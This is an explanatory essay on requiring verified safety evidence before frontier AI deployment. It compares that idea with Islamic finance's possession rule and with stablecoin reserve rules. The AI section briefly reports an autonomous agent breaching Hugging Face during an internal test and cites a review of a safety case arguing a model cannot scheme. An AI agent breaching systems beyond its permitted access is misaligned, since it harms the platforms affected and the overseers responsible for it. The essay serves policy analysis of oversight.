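# Requiring verified safety evidence before AI systems are deployed

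## What it means to require safety evidence before deployment

In some industries, a company may not sell a product until it has shown an official that the product is safe. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new type of airliner before passengers board it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews clinical trials before a drug goes on sale. In finance, some payments and sales must wait until someone confirms that the goods or reserves exist. Since about 2023, researchers, legislators and some AI companies have proposed similar rules for artificial intelligence, especially frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Under such a rule, a developer could not deploy a model until someone had checked evidence about its risks.

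### Weights, access and the four kinds of deployment

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets their values, which determine how the model responds to whatever a user types. Training the most capable models of 2024 cost more than a hundred million dollars, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing such models. The resulting weights are effectively a single computer file, and anyone who obtains it and has enough computing power to run it can use the model just as the company that paid for the training can.

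Most users never receive that file. They type into a website or an app, and the developer's servers run the model and send back the answer. Programmers can use the same service through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer can log these requests, filter the answers, close an account, or withdraw the model from everyone within hours. Someone who has the weights can instead run the model on rented machines, train away its safeguards, and share copies. The developer will not see this happen or be able to undo it.

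Deployment means putting an AI system to use, which a developer can do in four ways. It can use a model inside its own company, for instance to write code, before any outsider has access (internal deployment). It can open the model to selected customers or to the general public, usually through its servers. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model).

Not all definitions of deployment include a company's internal use of its own AI system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes it, because it defines deployment as both releasing a system to certain users and applying it to real-world tasks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines deployment decisions as decisions to release a system as a model, an application or a service, a wording that leaves out internal use. Google's safety policy, as quoted in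 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers risk "in both internal and external deployment".

### The four parts of a release condition

A release condition is a rule that forbids deployment until someone has accepted specified evidence. It needs a defined object, a claim about that object, someone to check the claim, and a point at which someone can stop the deployment.

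For example, suppose a roaster in Hamburg wants to buy coffee from an exporter in Santos, but neither wants to hand over money or goods first. The roaster's bank therefore issues a letter of credit, a promise to pay the exporter once the exporter provides certain documents, including an inspection certificate.

**The object** is what the evidence covers. For a coffee shipment, the paperwork identifies it by the number of bags, the grade and the container number. An AI system is harder to identify because the same weights behave differently with different safeguards, tools and users. Saparning's single-author preprint, *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), represents a deployment as S = (M, D, A, H, C, U): the model, its data, the actions it can take, human oversight, technical controls (including shutdown) and the intended use. If any entry changes, the old certificate describes a different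 system. This problem already arises in practice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind's argument for leaving the boundaries of the tested system unclear, including which tools and how much accumulated context the model would have in real use.

A law can also fail to cover the event that prompted it because of how it defines the systems it regulates. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later two members of Congress introduced a bill covering systems that companies offer to third parties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

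**The claim** about the coffee might be that the bags weigh what the invoice lists and the beans hold less than 12 per cent moisture. A claim can be true but irrelevant. In 1937 the laboratory of an American drug firm cleared a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat, after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe*.

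A developer can make the same mistake by reporting, truthfully, that it ran the best available tests. Buhl and colleagues say the claim must be about outcomes. Their illustrative example is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A reactor designer can at least begin to estimate such a probability from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have nothing comparable to use.

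**The checker** in the coffee trade is an inspection company that neither trader owns. Its staff sample the bags and sign a certificate. The bank's clerks never see the coffee. They compare the papers with the wording of the letter of credit, and they will pay for mouldy beans if the certificate is in order. The roaster's protection therefore depends on how good the inspector is.

Verifying AI safety evidence means having it checked by someone who does not rely on the developer's word. A company may learn a great deal when its own staff review its tests, but outsiders still have only the company's word for the result. In its policy, Google promises that a safety case "will be reviewed before deployment", without specifying in that sentence who will review it.

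The **stopping point** is the bank, which holds the money. AI has no equivalent by default, because the developer owns the model and decides when to turn it on. A legislature can create a stopping point by making unapproved release illegal. A firm that supplies chips, server space or insurance could create one by refusing its service. Internal deployment is harder to stop because it involves no customer, so there is no sale to block. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including internal use, first among five challenges to its own scheme. For published weights, the stopping point must come before the upload, because the weights can't be withheld afterwards.

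### Evaluations, audits and safety cases

Three kinds of work go by the name of safety evidence, and they answer different questions.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Testers might ask a model to break into a practice computer network, or try to talk it out of a refusal. The result shows how the model behaved under the conditions of the test.

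In an audit, an outside body examines the developer. It reads records, questions staff, and checks whether the company did what a law or its own published policy requires, and it may repeat some evaluations. Saparning complains that audits are mostly ad hoc, that the companies under review commission them, and that they "produce reports, not licenses". This is a fair description of an audit on its own, but the complaint is much weaker when a law attaches consequences to the audit.

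A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe in a given use. Buhl and colleagues divide it into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Their sketch for a current model uses an inability argument, which claims that the system cannot cause catastrophic harm even if it tries. To support this claim, they set capability red lines, such as a dangerous level of skill in some field, and the developer must show that the model stays below each one. Evaluation results serve as the evidence. The reader assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise.

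Safety cases came out of energy, petrochemicals and transport. Safety in these industries had traditionally meant following design rules, but after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that engineers could follow the rules without assessing their systems as a whole. Critics of safety cases say that they create false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners consider it effective.

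Like the coffee contract, a safety case specifies an object (in its scope) and a claim (in its objectives). It also gives reasons to believe the claim. Unlike the contract, it doesn't provide a checker or the power to stop a deployment, so a legislature, a regulator or a company board has to add those.

### Release conditions and filing duties

A filing duty requires a developer to publish or submit evidence, but nobody has to approve it before deployment. If the evidence is poor, a release condition blocks deployment, while under a filing duty the developer can deploy the model once it has filed, and any penalty comes later. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, imposes a filing duty. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe it as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government bodies powers to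 verify the companies' claims.

People often fail to distinguish collecting documents from refusing permission to deploy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares countries, has a single indicator for "approval, licensing or filing requirements", so a country can meet it by doing either.

A power to object lies between the two. The American drug law of 1938, which followed the sulfanilamide deaths, gave the FDA 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and if the agency did nothing, the drug could go on sale. Several current proposals for AI would similarly let officials block a release without requiring developers to get their approval first. An overworked or timid agency would let models through under these proposals but delay them under an approval rule. Much of the disagreement over requiring approval is about which of these failures would do more damage.

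### The proposals of 2024

People were already discussing the idea of approval for AI by 2023. *Certified Safe* lists Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, head of its rival Anthropic, among the idea's public supporters, and cites written material that both gave the US Senate that year. In 2024, three papers proposed designs based on the idea.

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, dealt with the burden of proof. Until then a developer could release a model as long as nobody had shown it to be dangerous. They wanted the developer to show that risks stay below thresholds that a regulator sets, and gave examples: 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The numbers are illustrative, and they lack a time period, without which no one could apply them. (One in 100,000 per day and per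 century are very different promises.)

The paper distinguishes three possible kinds of safety evidence about a model: behavioural evidence from its outputs, cognitive evidence from its internal workings, and developmental evidence from how the developer trained it. It also includes the developer's information security, safety culture and capacity to respond to an emergency. It contrasts this approach with the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is voluntary and does not specify how much risk is too much.

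*Certified Safe*, from August 2024, based its process on the FAA's procedure for new aircraft. The process covers any model whose training would use more than some large amount of computation. The developer first needs authorisation to train the model. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for lawful deployment, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator verifies them. A model that passes receives a card stating the conditions of lawful use.

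The process begins so early because the model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, whatever anyone later decides about deployment. The scheme depends on a complete list of requirements and a reliable experiment for each, both of which *Certified Safe* itself lists as challenges.

In October, Buhl and colleagues argued that companies could use safety cases to make their own decisions and regulators could use them to judge compliance. They expected the format to survive rapid technical change because it lets developers choose their methods. They also wrote that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of much more dangerous future systems, and that companies and regulators still had to build the capacity to review safety cases. Despite these gaps, safety cases had spread to the policies of leading developers and to international research agendas by March 2026, according to *Clear,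 Compelling Arguments* (2026).

### Three positions held now

Some want approval or something close to it. A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, modeled on the chartering of national banks, would require federal approval before high-risk systems are released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Amodei wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws and similar steps "are not enough", and he now proposes independent testing with a government power to block unsafe models, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports.

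Others would require disclosure and audits but let the developer decide whether to release. OpenAI, for example, supports the mandatory outside audits in a bill before Congress, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The main argument for starting this way, made by Singer and colleagues, is that premature rules can entrench bad policy, while disclosure produces the evidence for better rules.

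A third group doubts that present evidence is good enough to base the deployment decision on, whoever makes it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports them, judging current evaluations unreliable on both what models can do and how they tend to behave. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case argued that when a model's inner workings remain opaque, behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment.

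## Islamic finance and the rule that a sale needs a real asset

Islamic commercial law has contained something like a release condition since the seventh century. With a few exceptions, a merchant may not sell goods until he owns them and has taken possession. Modern Islamic banks do much of their business under this rule because it lets them earn money by trading in goods where a conventional bank would charge interest. *The Future Of Islamic Finance* (Simpson and Ahlesaadat, 2026) reports that the industry now has almost six trillion dollars in assets. Its banks have had half a century to find ways of meeting the rule on paper.

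### Interest, uncertainty and possession

The rule is one of several restrictions that jurists derive from the Quran and from reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. The best known is the ban on riba, or usury. Most contemporary scholars take riba to include any increase over the principal of a loan, according to Hegazy (2008), in *Islamic Liability (Ḍamān) as Practiced by Islamic Financial Institutions*. On this reading, a bank that lends 100 may ask for only 100 back. The Quranic verse that forbids riba also permits trade, and it mentions people who claimed the two were the same.

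Gharar, the second restriction, means excessive uncertainty in a contract. The jurists' standard examples are selling a fish still in the sea or a bird in the air. The buyer may pay and get nothing, so the sale is effectively a bet.

The possession rule comes from reports in which the Prophet told a trader not to sell what he did not have, and told buyers of food not to resell it before receiving it. The Sunni schools of law disagreed about which goods the rule covered. The Malikis applied it mainly to food, the Hanafis exempted land, and the Shafi'is applied it to everything. The rule reduces gharar, since a seller who holds the goods can deliver them. It also serves a principle that Hegazy translates as "gains follow the risk of loss". A seller who never owned the goods would have lost nothing if they were destroyed, so his profit looks much like interest.

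### A murabaha sale, step by step

Suppose a baker in Lahore needs an oven that costs 100 and can't pay for it until next year. A conventional bank would lend her 100 and collect 110. An Islamic bank can offer a murabaha, a sale at a disclosed mark-up, which in its modern form goes like this:

1. The baker promises to buy the oven from the bank once the bank has acquired it.
2. The bank buys the oven from the manufacturer for 100 and takes possession.
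3. The bank sells the oven to the baker for 110, payable in a year.

If nothing goes wrong, the baker pays 110 under either contract. But if the oven burns in the bank's warehouse between the second and third steps, the bank loses 100 and the baker owes nothing, whereas a borrower whose new oven burns still owes the lender 110. A murabaha seller, unlike a lender, must also deliver an oven that meets the agreed description and that nobody else has a claim to.

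If the baker pays six months late, a lender charging simple interest of 10 per cent a year can also claim more, 115 in total, while the murabaha price stays at 110. Banks do write late fees into these contracts, but Hegazy reports that contemporary scholars tolerate them only if the customer could have paid on time and the money goes to charity. A murabaha of this kind can't help if the baker needs cash for wages, because there is no asset to sell her.

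Islamic law therefore allows the bank to earn the profit of 10 only if it owns the oven for a time. The law permits the debt itself and charging more for later payment in a sale.

### Goods that do not exist yet

Applied strictly, the possession rule would stop a farmer from selling next season's wheat and a shipyard from selling a ship it hasn't built yet. Jurists allow both, under separate contracts with their own conditions.

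In a salam sale, the buyer pays now for goods that the seller will deliver later. The Prophet found the people of Medina buying dates a year or more in advance, and he told them to fix the measure, the weight and the time of delivery. Later jurists added that the buyer must pay the full price at the outset, since otherwise the two sides would be exchanging one debt for another. The goods must also be of a kind that the seller can replace. A farmer may sell ten tonnes of wheat of a stated grade, but not ten tonnes from one field. If his crop fails, he can buy the same grade in the market and deliver that. If nobody has any wheat, the buyer can wait or take the money back.

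Istisna is a contract for something that has to be made, such as a building or a ship. The maker supplies the materials and works to an agreed specification, and the customer may pay in stages. A bank can enter two such contracts, one to deliver a ship to a customer for 110 and another to have a shipyard build it for 100. The two contracts must stay independent, so if the shipyard goes bankrupt, the bank still owes its customer a ship.

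In both contracts, jurists replaced the requirement that the goods exist with other safeguards. The rule would have meant very little if they had waived it for everything a seller expected to have.

### Who certifies, and who pays

An Islamic bank relies on a Shariah board, a committee of scholars who decide whether its products comply with Islamic law. The industry's main standard-setter is the Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI), in Bahrain. AAOIFI says about 50 regulators in more than 40 countries adopt or recognise its standards, according to The Lahore Times' *Pakistan's Riba Deadline Looms As Islamic Finance Scholars Meet* (2026). Pakistan's central bank has written 20 of them into its rules for Islamic banks. In Saudi Arabia they are voluntary but are the benchmark for good practice, according to King & Spalding's *Impact of AAOIFI's Shariah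 Standard No 62 on Saudi Arabia* (2026).

The *Shari'ah Governance Framework* of the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates describes several layers of oversight. An Islamic bank's general assembly forms a committee of scholars. The central bank examines their qualifications, and a national body, the Higher Shari'ah Authority, must approve their appointment. The committee reviews the contracts for a new product before launch. One internal department then monitors the transactions and another audits them. The central bank also sends its own examiners, who can order corrections and, for serious violations, impose penalties. An external Shari'ah audit is optional. Approval is a true release condition because it comes before the sale, but the bank's own employees do most of the routine checking.

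Banks also commonly pay the scholars who approve their contracts, and the best-known scholars sit on many boards at once. A firm can also hire a certifier for a single line of business. TradeArabia's *Dar Global unit signs shariah services deal with SRB* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the investment arm of the property developer Dar Global appointed Shariyah Review Bureau to provide "governance, certification and assurance services" for its Shariah-compliant offering. AI developers who choose and pay their own auditors create the same conflict of interest.

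It is hard to say how much the fees distort the scholars' judgement, since a scholar who approves anything will eventually lose the reputation that banks pay for. Boards had another reason to be lenient, according to Muhammad Taqi Usmani, a Pakistani jurist who chaired AAOIFI's Shariah council and sat on many banks' boards. He wrote that boards had permitted operations resembling "stratagems" to help Islamic banks through their early years. They had expected the banks to move on to genuine trade and investment, but the banks had moved further away from these.

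### Fifteen minutes of ownership

Hegazy read contracts from Islamic banks and did field research in Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Egypt. Banks were reluctant to show their contracts, so his sample is small and can't establish how common each clause was. It is also about twenty years old. The contracts do show in detail how a bank can own an asset, such as an oven, without bearing the risks of ownership.

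One way for a bank to reduce the risk of ownership is to own the asset very briefly. Some Shariah boards required no minimum period between the bank's purchase and its sale to the customer. Others, responding to criticism, required an interval. The general counsel of Devon Bank, an American provider of Islamic finance, told Hegazy that his bank waited at least fifteen minutes. Suppose an oven worth 100 has a one per cent chance of being destroyed in any year. There are 35,040 quarter-hours in a year, so the bank's expected loss from owning the oven for a quarter-hour is less than 0.00003, against a profit of 10. Banks commonly insured the goods as well, and added the premium to the customer's price.

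Another method is to use the contract to shift the bank's risk to the customer. One agreement placed the goods at the "sole risk of Purchaser" from the moment the vendor's risk ended. It also had the customer buy the goods as the bank's agent and then guarantee to the bank, the legal seller, that they were sound and free of other people's claims. She had to pay the full price even if the goods were lost. Hegazy asks what justifies the bank's profit if the buyer does everything a merchant would normally do to earn it. He says banks use these clauses because they know how to manage financial assets but have no particular skill in looking after physical goods. Several conferences of jurists declared contracts with such clauses void, but banks went on using them.

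A Shariah board that checks only whether the bank held title between the two sales will approve all this. Similarly, an AI developer could satisfy a rule that requires only a safety case by filing a weak one.

### Tawarruq, or how to sell metal to someone who wants cash

The baker who needed money for wages can still get it through an arrangement called tawarruq. The bank buys 100 worth of metal on a commodity market and sells it to her for 110, payable in a year. She then appoints the bank as her agent to sell the metal to a third party for 100 in cash. The metal stays where it is throughout, and she ends up with 100 today and a debt of 110.

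In the older form of tawarruq, a person bought goods on credit and sold them in the market himself, and many jurists accepted this. He might have to search for a buyer and get only 95. In organised tawarruq, the bank arranges every step. A customer in Riyadh described his case to Hegazy in 2006. The agreement stated that the bank had already bought the commodity, but the space for the inventory certificate that would have proved it was blank. Hegazy found that customers typically signed the promise, the purchase and the agency agreement at one meeting. If the metal lost value in the few minutes between the trades, the customer bore the loss.

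The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists attached to what is now the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, ruled on the practice at its session in Sharjah in April 2009. It allowed the older form but prohibited the organised one, reasoning that the bank and the customer arrange the trades between themselves as a way to exchange cash now for a larger debt later, which is riba. The Academy judged the contracts by their combined effect, even though each might be valid alone.

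It did not stop the practice, because the Academy has no power over banks. AAOIFI's standard permits tawarruq under conditions meant to keep the trades genuine, and national regulators decide for themselves. A small industry of brokers supplies the metal trades. Two of them, Eiger Trading and DDCAP Group, were among the "gold partners" of AAOIFI's annual conference in October 2026, alongside several Islamic banks, according to The AZB's *AAOIFI Concludes 24th Annual Shari’ah Boards Conference in Bahrain*. Some of the conference's sponsors therefore have a direct interest in what AAOIFI permits, though sponsoring a conference is some way from buying a ruling.

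### Sukuk and the promise to buy back

Sukuk are the Islamic counterpart of bonds. A bondholder lends money to a company and receives interest, while a sukuk holder is supposed to own a share of an asset or a business and receive part of what it earns, so the holder can also lose money.

In practice, the company raising the money usually promises to buy the assets back when the certificates mature. *Purchase Undertakings in Recent Sukuk Issuances* (Motani and Coats, 2019) describes the usual promise in sukuk structured as partnerships, which is to buy the investors' units at their original book value, equal to the face value of the certificates. Investors who put in 100 million dollars therefore get 100 million back, whether the assets are worth 60 million or 140 million at maturity.

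Usmani criticized this promise and two related devices in *Sukuk and their Contemporary Applications*, an essay on the website IslamiCity. The first device fixes the investors' return at a percentage tied to market interest rates and gives any profit above that to the manager as an incentive for good work. Usmani shows why this incentive makes no sense with the example of an enterprise that should earn 15 per cent when the interest rate is 5 per cent. If bad management reduces the profit to 10 per cent, the manager still receives the 5 per cent above the interest rate as a reward for good work.

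Under the second device, the manager lends the investors the difference if profits fall below the fixed percentage, and recovers it later from better profits or from the final sale of the assets. Usmani found nothing in Islamic law to justify this, because the manager has usually also sold the investors the assets, and the Prophet forbade making a sale conditional on a loan. The two devices and the buy-back together give investors a fixed return and their capital back, as a bond would.

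Defenders of the buy-back argued that the promise was lawful because holders of sukuk in leased property were co-owners rather than business partners. A business partner may not guarantee another partner's capital, but people who merely own property together, such as heirs who inherit a house, are strangers with respect to each other's shares. Usmani replied that people buy sukuk to earn a profit together, which makes it a business partnership whatever the documents call it. Issuers also argued that the rating agencies would not give sukuk a good rating without guaranteed capital. Usmani answered that an Islamic product should not depend on the approval of agencies that measure quality by the absence of shared risk.

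AAOIFI's Shariah board discussed sukuk in three sessions, in Medina, Mecca and Bahrain, between June 2007 and February 2008, according to AAOIFI (2009). It required that sukuk holders own real assets, and it barred a manager, partner or agent from promising in advance to buy them back at face value. It still allowed a buy-back at market value or at a price agreed at the time of purchase. The board also said that Shariah boards should read the contracts and check how the parties carried them out, as well as approving the structure. Arab News' *AAOIFI Proposals Spark Fresh Sukuk Debate* reports that bankers worried about future sukuk issues, and that one scholar had reportedly called 80 per cent of existing structures un-Islamic.

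In *Islamic Ṣukūk (Tawriq)* (2009), the International Islamic Fiqh Academy took the same position on face-value redemption, and Bahrain's central bank later wrote the prohibition into its rulebook. But when the State Bank of Pakistan adopted AAOIFI's sukuk standard, it added a footnote exempting sukuk structured as leases or as co-ownership of property from the prohibition. This made the argument Usmani had rejected the rule in Pakistan, his own country.

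### Dana Gas disowns its certificates

In June 2017 Dana Gas, a natural gas producer in the United Arab Emirates, announced that about $700 million of its sukuk certificates no longer complied with Islamic law and were therefore unlawful in the country. It had sold them as Shariah-compliant in 2013, with the approval of Shariah advisers. The certificates were due for repayment that October, and the company was short of cash. It offered the holders new certificates that would pay less than half as much.

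The sukuk took the form of a mudaraba, in which investors supply the capital and a manager runs the business for a share of the profit. Dana Gas had also promised to buy the investors out at face value, and AAOIFI had ruled against this kind of promise five years before the sale. The defect was therefore already known in 2013, but neither the company nor its investors had much reason to dwell on it then. By 2017 the company owed $700 million on the sukuk and had a strong reason to raise it.

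The dispute reached the High Court in London because English law governed the buy-back promise. In November 2017 the court held that the promise was valid and enforceable, regardless of whether the rest of the arrangement was valid under Emirati law. The two sides settled the following year. The investors' strongest protection was an ordinary English contract, and the Shariah certificate gave them no remedy when the company that had obtained it reversed its position.

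### Draft Standard 62

AAOIFI has since tried to settle the matter with a draft sukuk standard, No. 62, published in November 2023. It would require an actual transfer of ownership in sukuk that involve leased assets, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates*. Most sukuk today are "asset-based", meaning that the assets stay on the company's balance sheet and investors depend on its promise to pay. The draft would push the market towards "asset-backed" sukuk, in which investors own the assets.

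The difference matters most if the company fails. Holders of asset-based sukuk rank alongside its other creditors. Holders of asset-backed sukuk own the asset, such as an office building, so the other creditors have no claim to it, and the holders' recovery depends on that asset. An analyst at the rating agency Moody's makes both points in *Sukuk at a turning point* (Naoufal, 2026). Fitch's head of Islamic finance adds that legal ownership would not by itself ensure better recoveries, because it has rarely been tested in a default in the main issuing countries.

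Investors have objected strongly. Many hold sukuk in portfolios reserved for bonds, and an instrument with variable returns might no longer qualify. Fitch has warned that it could not rate sukuk whose repayment depended on the market price of the assets, according to Zawya's *AAOIFI Standard 62's final form, adoption to determine impact on sukuk*. Usmani complained of this same dependence on rating agencies. Governments have a different difficulty, because a state that raises money against an airport may be unwilling, or constitutionally unable, to let investors own it.

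In April 2025 AAOIFI said its scholars were amending the draft in response to comments (*Press Release from the Accounting and Auditing Organisation for Islamic Financial Institutions*, 2025). By November it had dropped its plan to adopt the standard that year. "We have put it on hold," its secretary general, Omar Mustafa Ansari, told Bloomberg News in an interview carried by Accounting Today (*Islamic finance body delays rule shift after investor warnings*). He promised at least one more round of consultation, a transition period, and an exemption for sukuk already on the market. The negotiators wanted a structure that would pay like debt in ordinary times and convert to ownership on default. Naoufal reports that the standard was still a draft in June 2026, and The Lahore Times does not list it among the five subjects of AAOIFI's conference that October.

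Some issuers have already acted on the draft. According to Simpson and Ahlesaadat, Saudi Arabia structured a sovereign sukuk in line with it in September 2025, and demand far exceeded the amount on offer. So at least one government could transfer assets and still find buyers, though a rich state with many willing lenders is the easiest case. In the Emirates, issuers began adding asset-transfer clauses to their documents and then scaled them back. Malaysia's securities regulator took a softer approach in June 2026, issuing guidance that asks Shariah advisers to consider the wider purposes of Islamic law as well as formal compliance (Securities Commission Malaysia, *SC Issues Guidance Note on Sukuk to Strengthen Alignment with Maqasid al-Shariah*, 2026).

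Buy-backs at face value are still in use eighteen years after AAOIFI ruled against them. AAOIFI can state what a genuine sale requires, but it cannot stop issuers from selling sukuk that don't meet those requirements, and it keeps no official record of which sukuk it approves. Issuers, investors and rating agencies are used to the existing product, and regulators would have to impose a change that few in the market want.

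### Rights, software and constructive possession

Unlike ovens, wheat and airports, software is not a physical thing, so jurists had to decide whether it was property before they could apply a rule about owning and possessing an asset to it.

The classical Sunni schools disagreed about what counts as property. The Hanafis defined it as something that people want and can store for later use, which excluded bare rights and the use of a thing, such as living in a house for a year. The other three schools counted uses as property because people pay for them. In the twentieth century, jurists debated the same question about copyright. Some held that someone who buys a book owns it entirely and may copy it. Others replied that nothing in the Quran or the Prophet's teaching limits ownership to tangible things, and that commercial custom may determine what has value.

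The second view largely prevailed. In 1988, the Fiqh Academy ruled in Kuwait that trade names, trademarks, copyrights and inventions belong to their owners, have financial value and deserve protection. Owners may sell them as long as the sale involves no gharar or fraud. Copyright covers computer programs, so a company can own, sell or license one.

Possession is harder to establish for a copyright, which can't be physically handed over. Jurists already recognized constructive possession for goods that are hard to move. A buyer has it when the seller has removed every obstacle to his using or disposing of the goods, even if they stay where they are. Examples include handing over the keys to a house and crediting money to a bank account. The Fiqh Academy endorsed the idea in 1990, and AAOIFI has a standard on possession, No. 18, which appears in a collection published by the State Bank of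 Pakistan. What counts as possession depends on the kind of goods and on local custom. Risk must pass with control, so if the house burns down after the buyer has the keys, he bears the loss.

Tawarruq relies on the idea that a document can stand in for physical delivery. Contemporary jurists generally accept a title document or an inventory certificate as equivalent to delivery, so a bank can take possession of metal without visiting the warehouse. The idea is reasonable, but it fails when the certificate refers to no particular metal or when, as in Riyadh, nobody has filled in its details.

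By the same reasoning, a buyer would take possession of a program when the seller gives him a working copy, or the password and licence that let him run it. But the test of risk is of little use here. An oven has one possessor at a time, and somebody bears a loss if it is destroyed. A software company keeps the original when it delivers a copy, and can replace a damaged copy at almost no cost. Its valuable asset is the right to stop others from copying the program, which the ruling of 1988 protects. A court can enforce that right against a known infringer, but it can't recover every copy once strangers have the file.

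## Stablecoins and the reserves behind a digital token

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one US dollar. The main risk to holders is that the issuer won't have the money. They have little reason to fear that somebody will copy the token, even though it consists only of data, like a computer program.

Suppose the coffee roaster in Hamburg wants to pay the exporter in Santos with stablecoins. She sends an issuer 50,000 dollars. The issuer adds the money to its reserve, creates ("mints") 50,000 tokens and sends them to her. She sends them to the exporter, and the transfer takes a few minutes at any hour of the day. He returns them to the issuer, which pays him 50,000 dollars and destroys ("burns") the tokens. Most people buy and sell stablecoins on an exchange and never deal with the issuer, but the price stays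 near a dollar because somebody can always redeem tokens with the issuer for a dollar each.

The issuer makes its money by investing the reserve. If it holds 40 billion dollars in safe assets that yield 4 per cent, it earns 1.6 billion a year. Riskier assets at 6 per cent would bring in another 800 million. The issuer would keep this gain, but the token holders would bear much of the loss if the assets failed. The holders therefore have good reason to want the reserve checked.

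### How a ledger prevents double spending

If a digital dollar were a file on the roaster's laptop, she could email it to the exporter and use a copy to pay her landlord. Computer scientists call this double spending. A bank prevents it by keeping the official record of balances. A blockchain replaces that central bookkeeper with many computers that each hold a copy of the same ledger and follow a common procedure to agree on every change.

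The ledger lists how many tokens each address holds. An address resembles an account number, and anyone who knows its private key, a long secret number, can sign payments from it. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, a payment works like this:

1. The roaster signs a message that moves 50,000 tokens from her address to the exporter's.
2. The computers on the network check that the signature is valid and that her address holds enough tokens.
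3. Every 12 seconds, one computer can propose a batch of payments, called a block, and others vote on it.
4. Each computer applies the accepted block to its own copy of the ledger.

If she has only 50,000 tokens and signs a second message sending them to her landlord, the payment that comes first in the agreed order empties her address, and the other fails. To reverse the first payment, she would need the network to accept a different history. The voters can lose their deposits if they vote for two conflicting histories.

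Anyone can download the whole ledger, but it only shows who holds what. A stolen private key is more serious because the thief can sign payments with it. Even then, the thief and the owner can't both spend the same token.

In September 2022, a group that opposed a change to Ethereum kept a separate version of the ledger running, which duplicated every token on the network, including tens of billions of dollars in stablecoins. Tether and Circle, the two largest stablecoin issuers, had said they would support only the main version. The duplicate stablecoins were practically worthless because nobody would pay a dollar for them.

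A holder cannot tell from any of this whether the issuer has the money. A program on the ledger mints tokens whenever someone with the right key instructs it to, and it normally has no connection to the issuer's bank account.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

The American rule on stablecoin reserves comes from the *GENIUS Act*, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025. The act allows only permitted issuers to issue payment stablecoins in the United States. Anyone who knowingly takes part in a violation faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to five years in prison, or both.

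A company needs approval from a federal or state regulator to become a permitted issuer. This is a weak release condition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026), an application counts as approved if the regulator does not act within 120 days, and the regulator must justify any refusal. The American drug law of 1938 had a similar default.

An approved issuer doesn't need permission for each new token. It must instead keep reserves worth at least as much as all its outstanding tokens, and Congress limited what it may hold:

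- cash and balances at the Federal Reserve
- deposits at insured banks that it can withdraw on demand
- US Treasury securities that mature within 93 days
- overnight repurchase agreements, which are in effect loans secured by Treasury securities
- government money market funds that invest only in the assets above
- similarly liquid federal assets that its regulator approves

The issuer may also hold most of these reserve assets in tokenized form. The 93-day limit on maturities matters because the price of a long-term bond can fall sharply when interest rates rise, while the price of a Treasury bill due next month hardly moves. The issuer may not pledge or reuse the reserve, with narrow exceptions. It also may not pay interest to holders.

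Each month, the issuer must publish a report on the number of tokens outstanding and the amount and composition of the reserve, including where it keeps the assets. A registered accounting firm examines the report, and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify to the regulator that it is accurate. If they knowingly certify a false report, they face the same criminal penalties as executives who certify false company accounts, which reach $5 million and 20 years in prison for wilful offences.

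The Act also requires the issuer to keep some control over tokens it has sold. To issue tokens, it must have the technical ability to obey a lawful order to seize, freeze or burn them, or to block their transfer. Some issuers already had this power. The Federal Register (2026), where the government publishes proposed rules, cites carrying out a court order as one example of how the power is used.

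A regulator can order an issuer that breaks the rules to stop issuing. From July 2028, exchanges and similar businesses may offer Americans only stablecoins from permitted issuers or qualifying foreign ones. The Act does not restrict direct transfers between two individuals, so a token from an unapproved issuer could still circulate, but it would be hard to sell.

### The rules in force in December 2026

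Issuers do not yet have to follow these requirements. According to Paul, Weiss' *GENIUS Act Ushers in Comprehensive Federal Regulation of Payment Stablecoins*, the Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, 18 months after it was signed, or 120 days after the main regulators issue their final rules, whichever comes first. The regulators missed their one-year deadline for writing those rules.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and will supervise many of the new issuers, was the first to finish. It published its final rule on 21 October 2026, as The Block's *First out the gate* (2026) reports, and the rule takes effect on the same January day as the Act. The OCC has not yet opened applications, according to National Law Review's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule*, and its rules on money laundering and sanctions will come separately.

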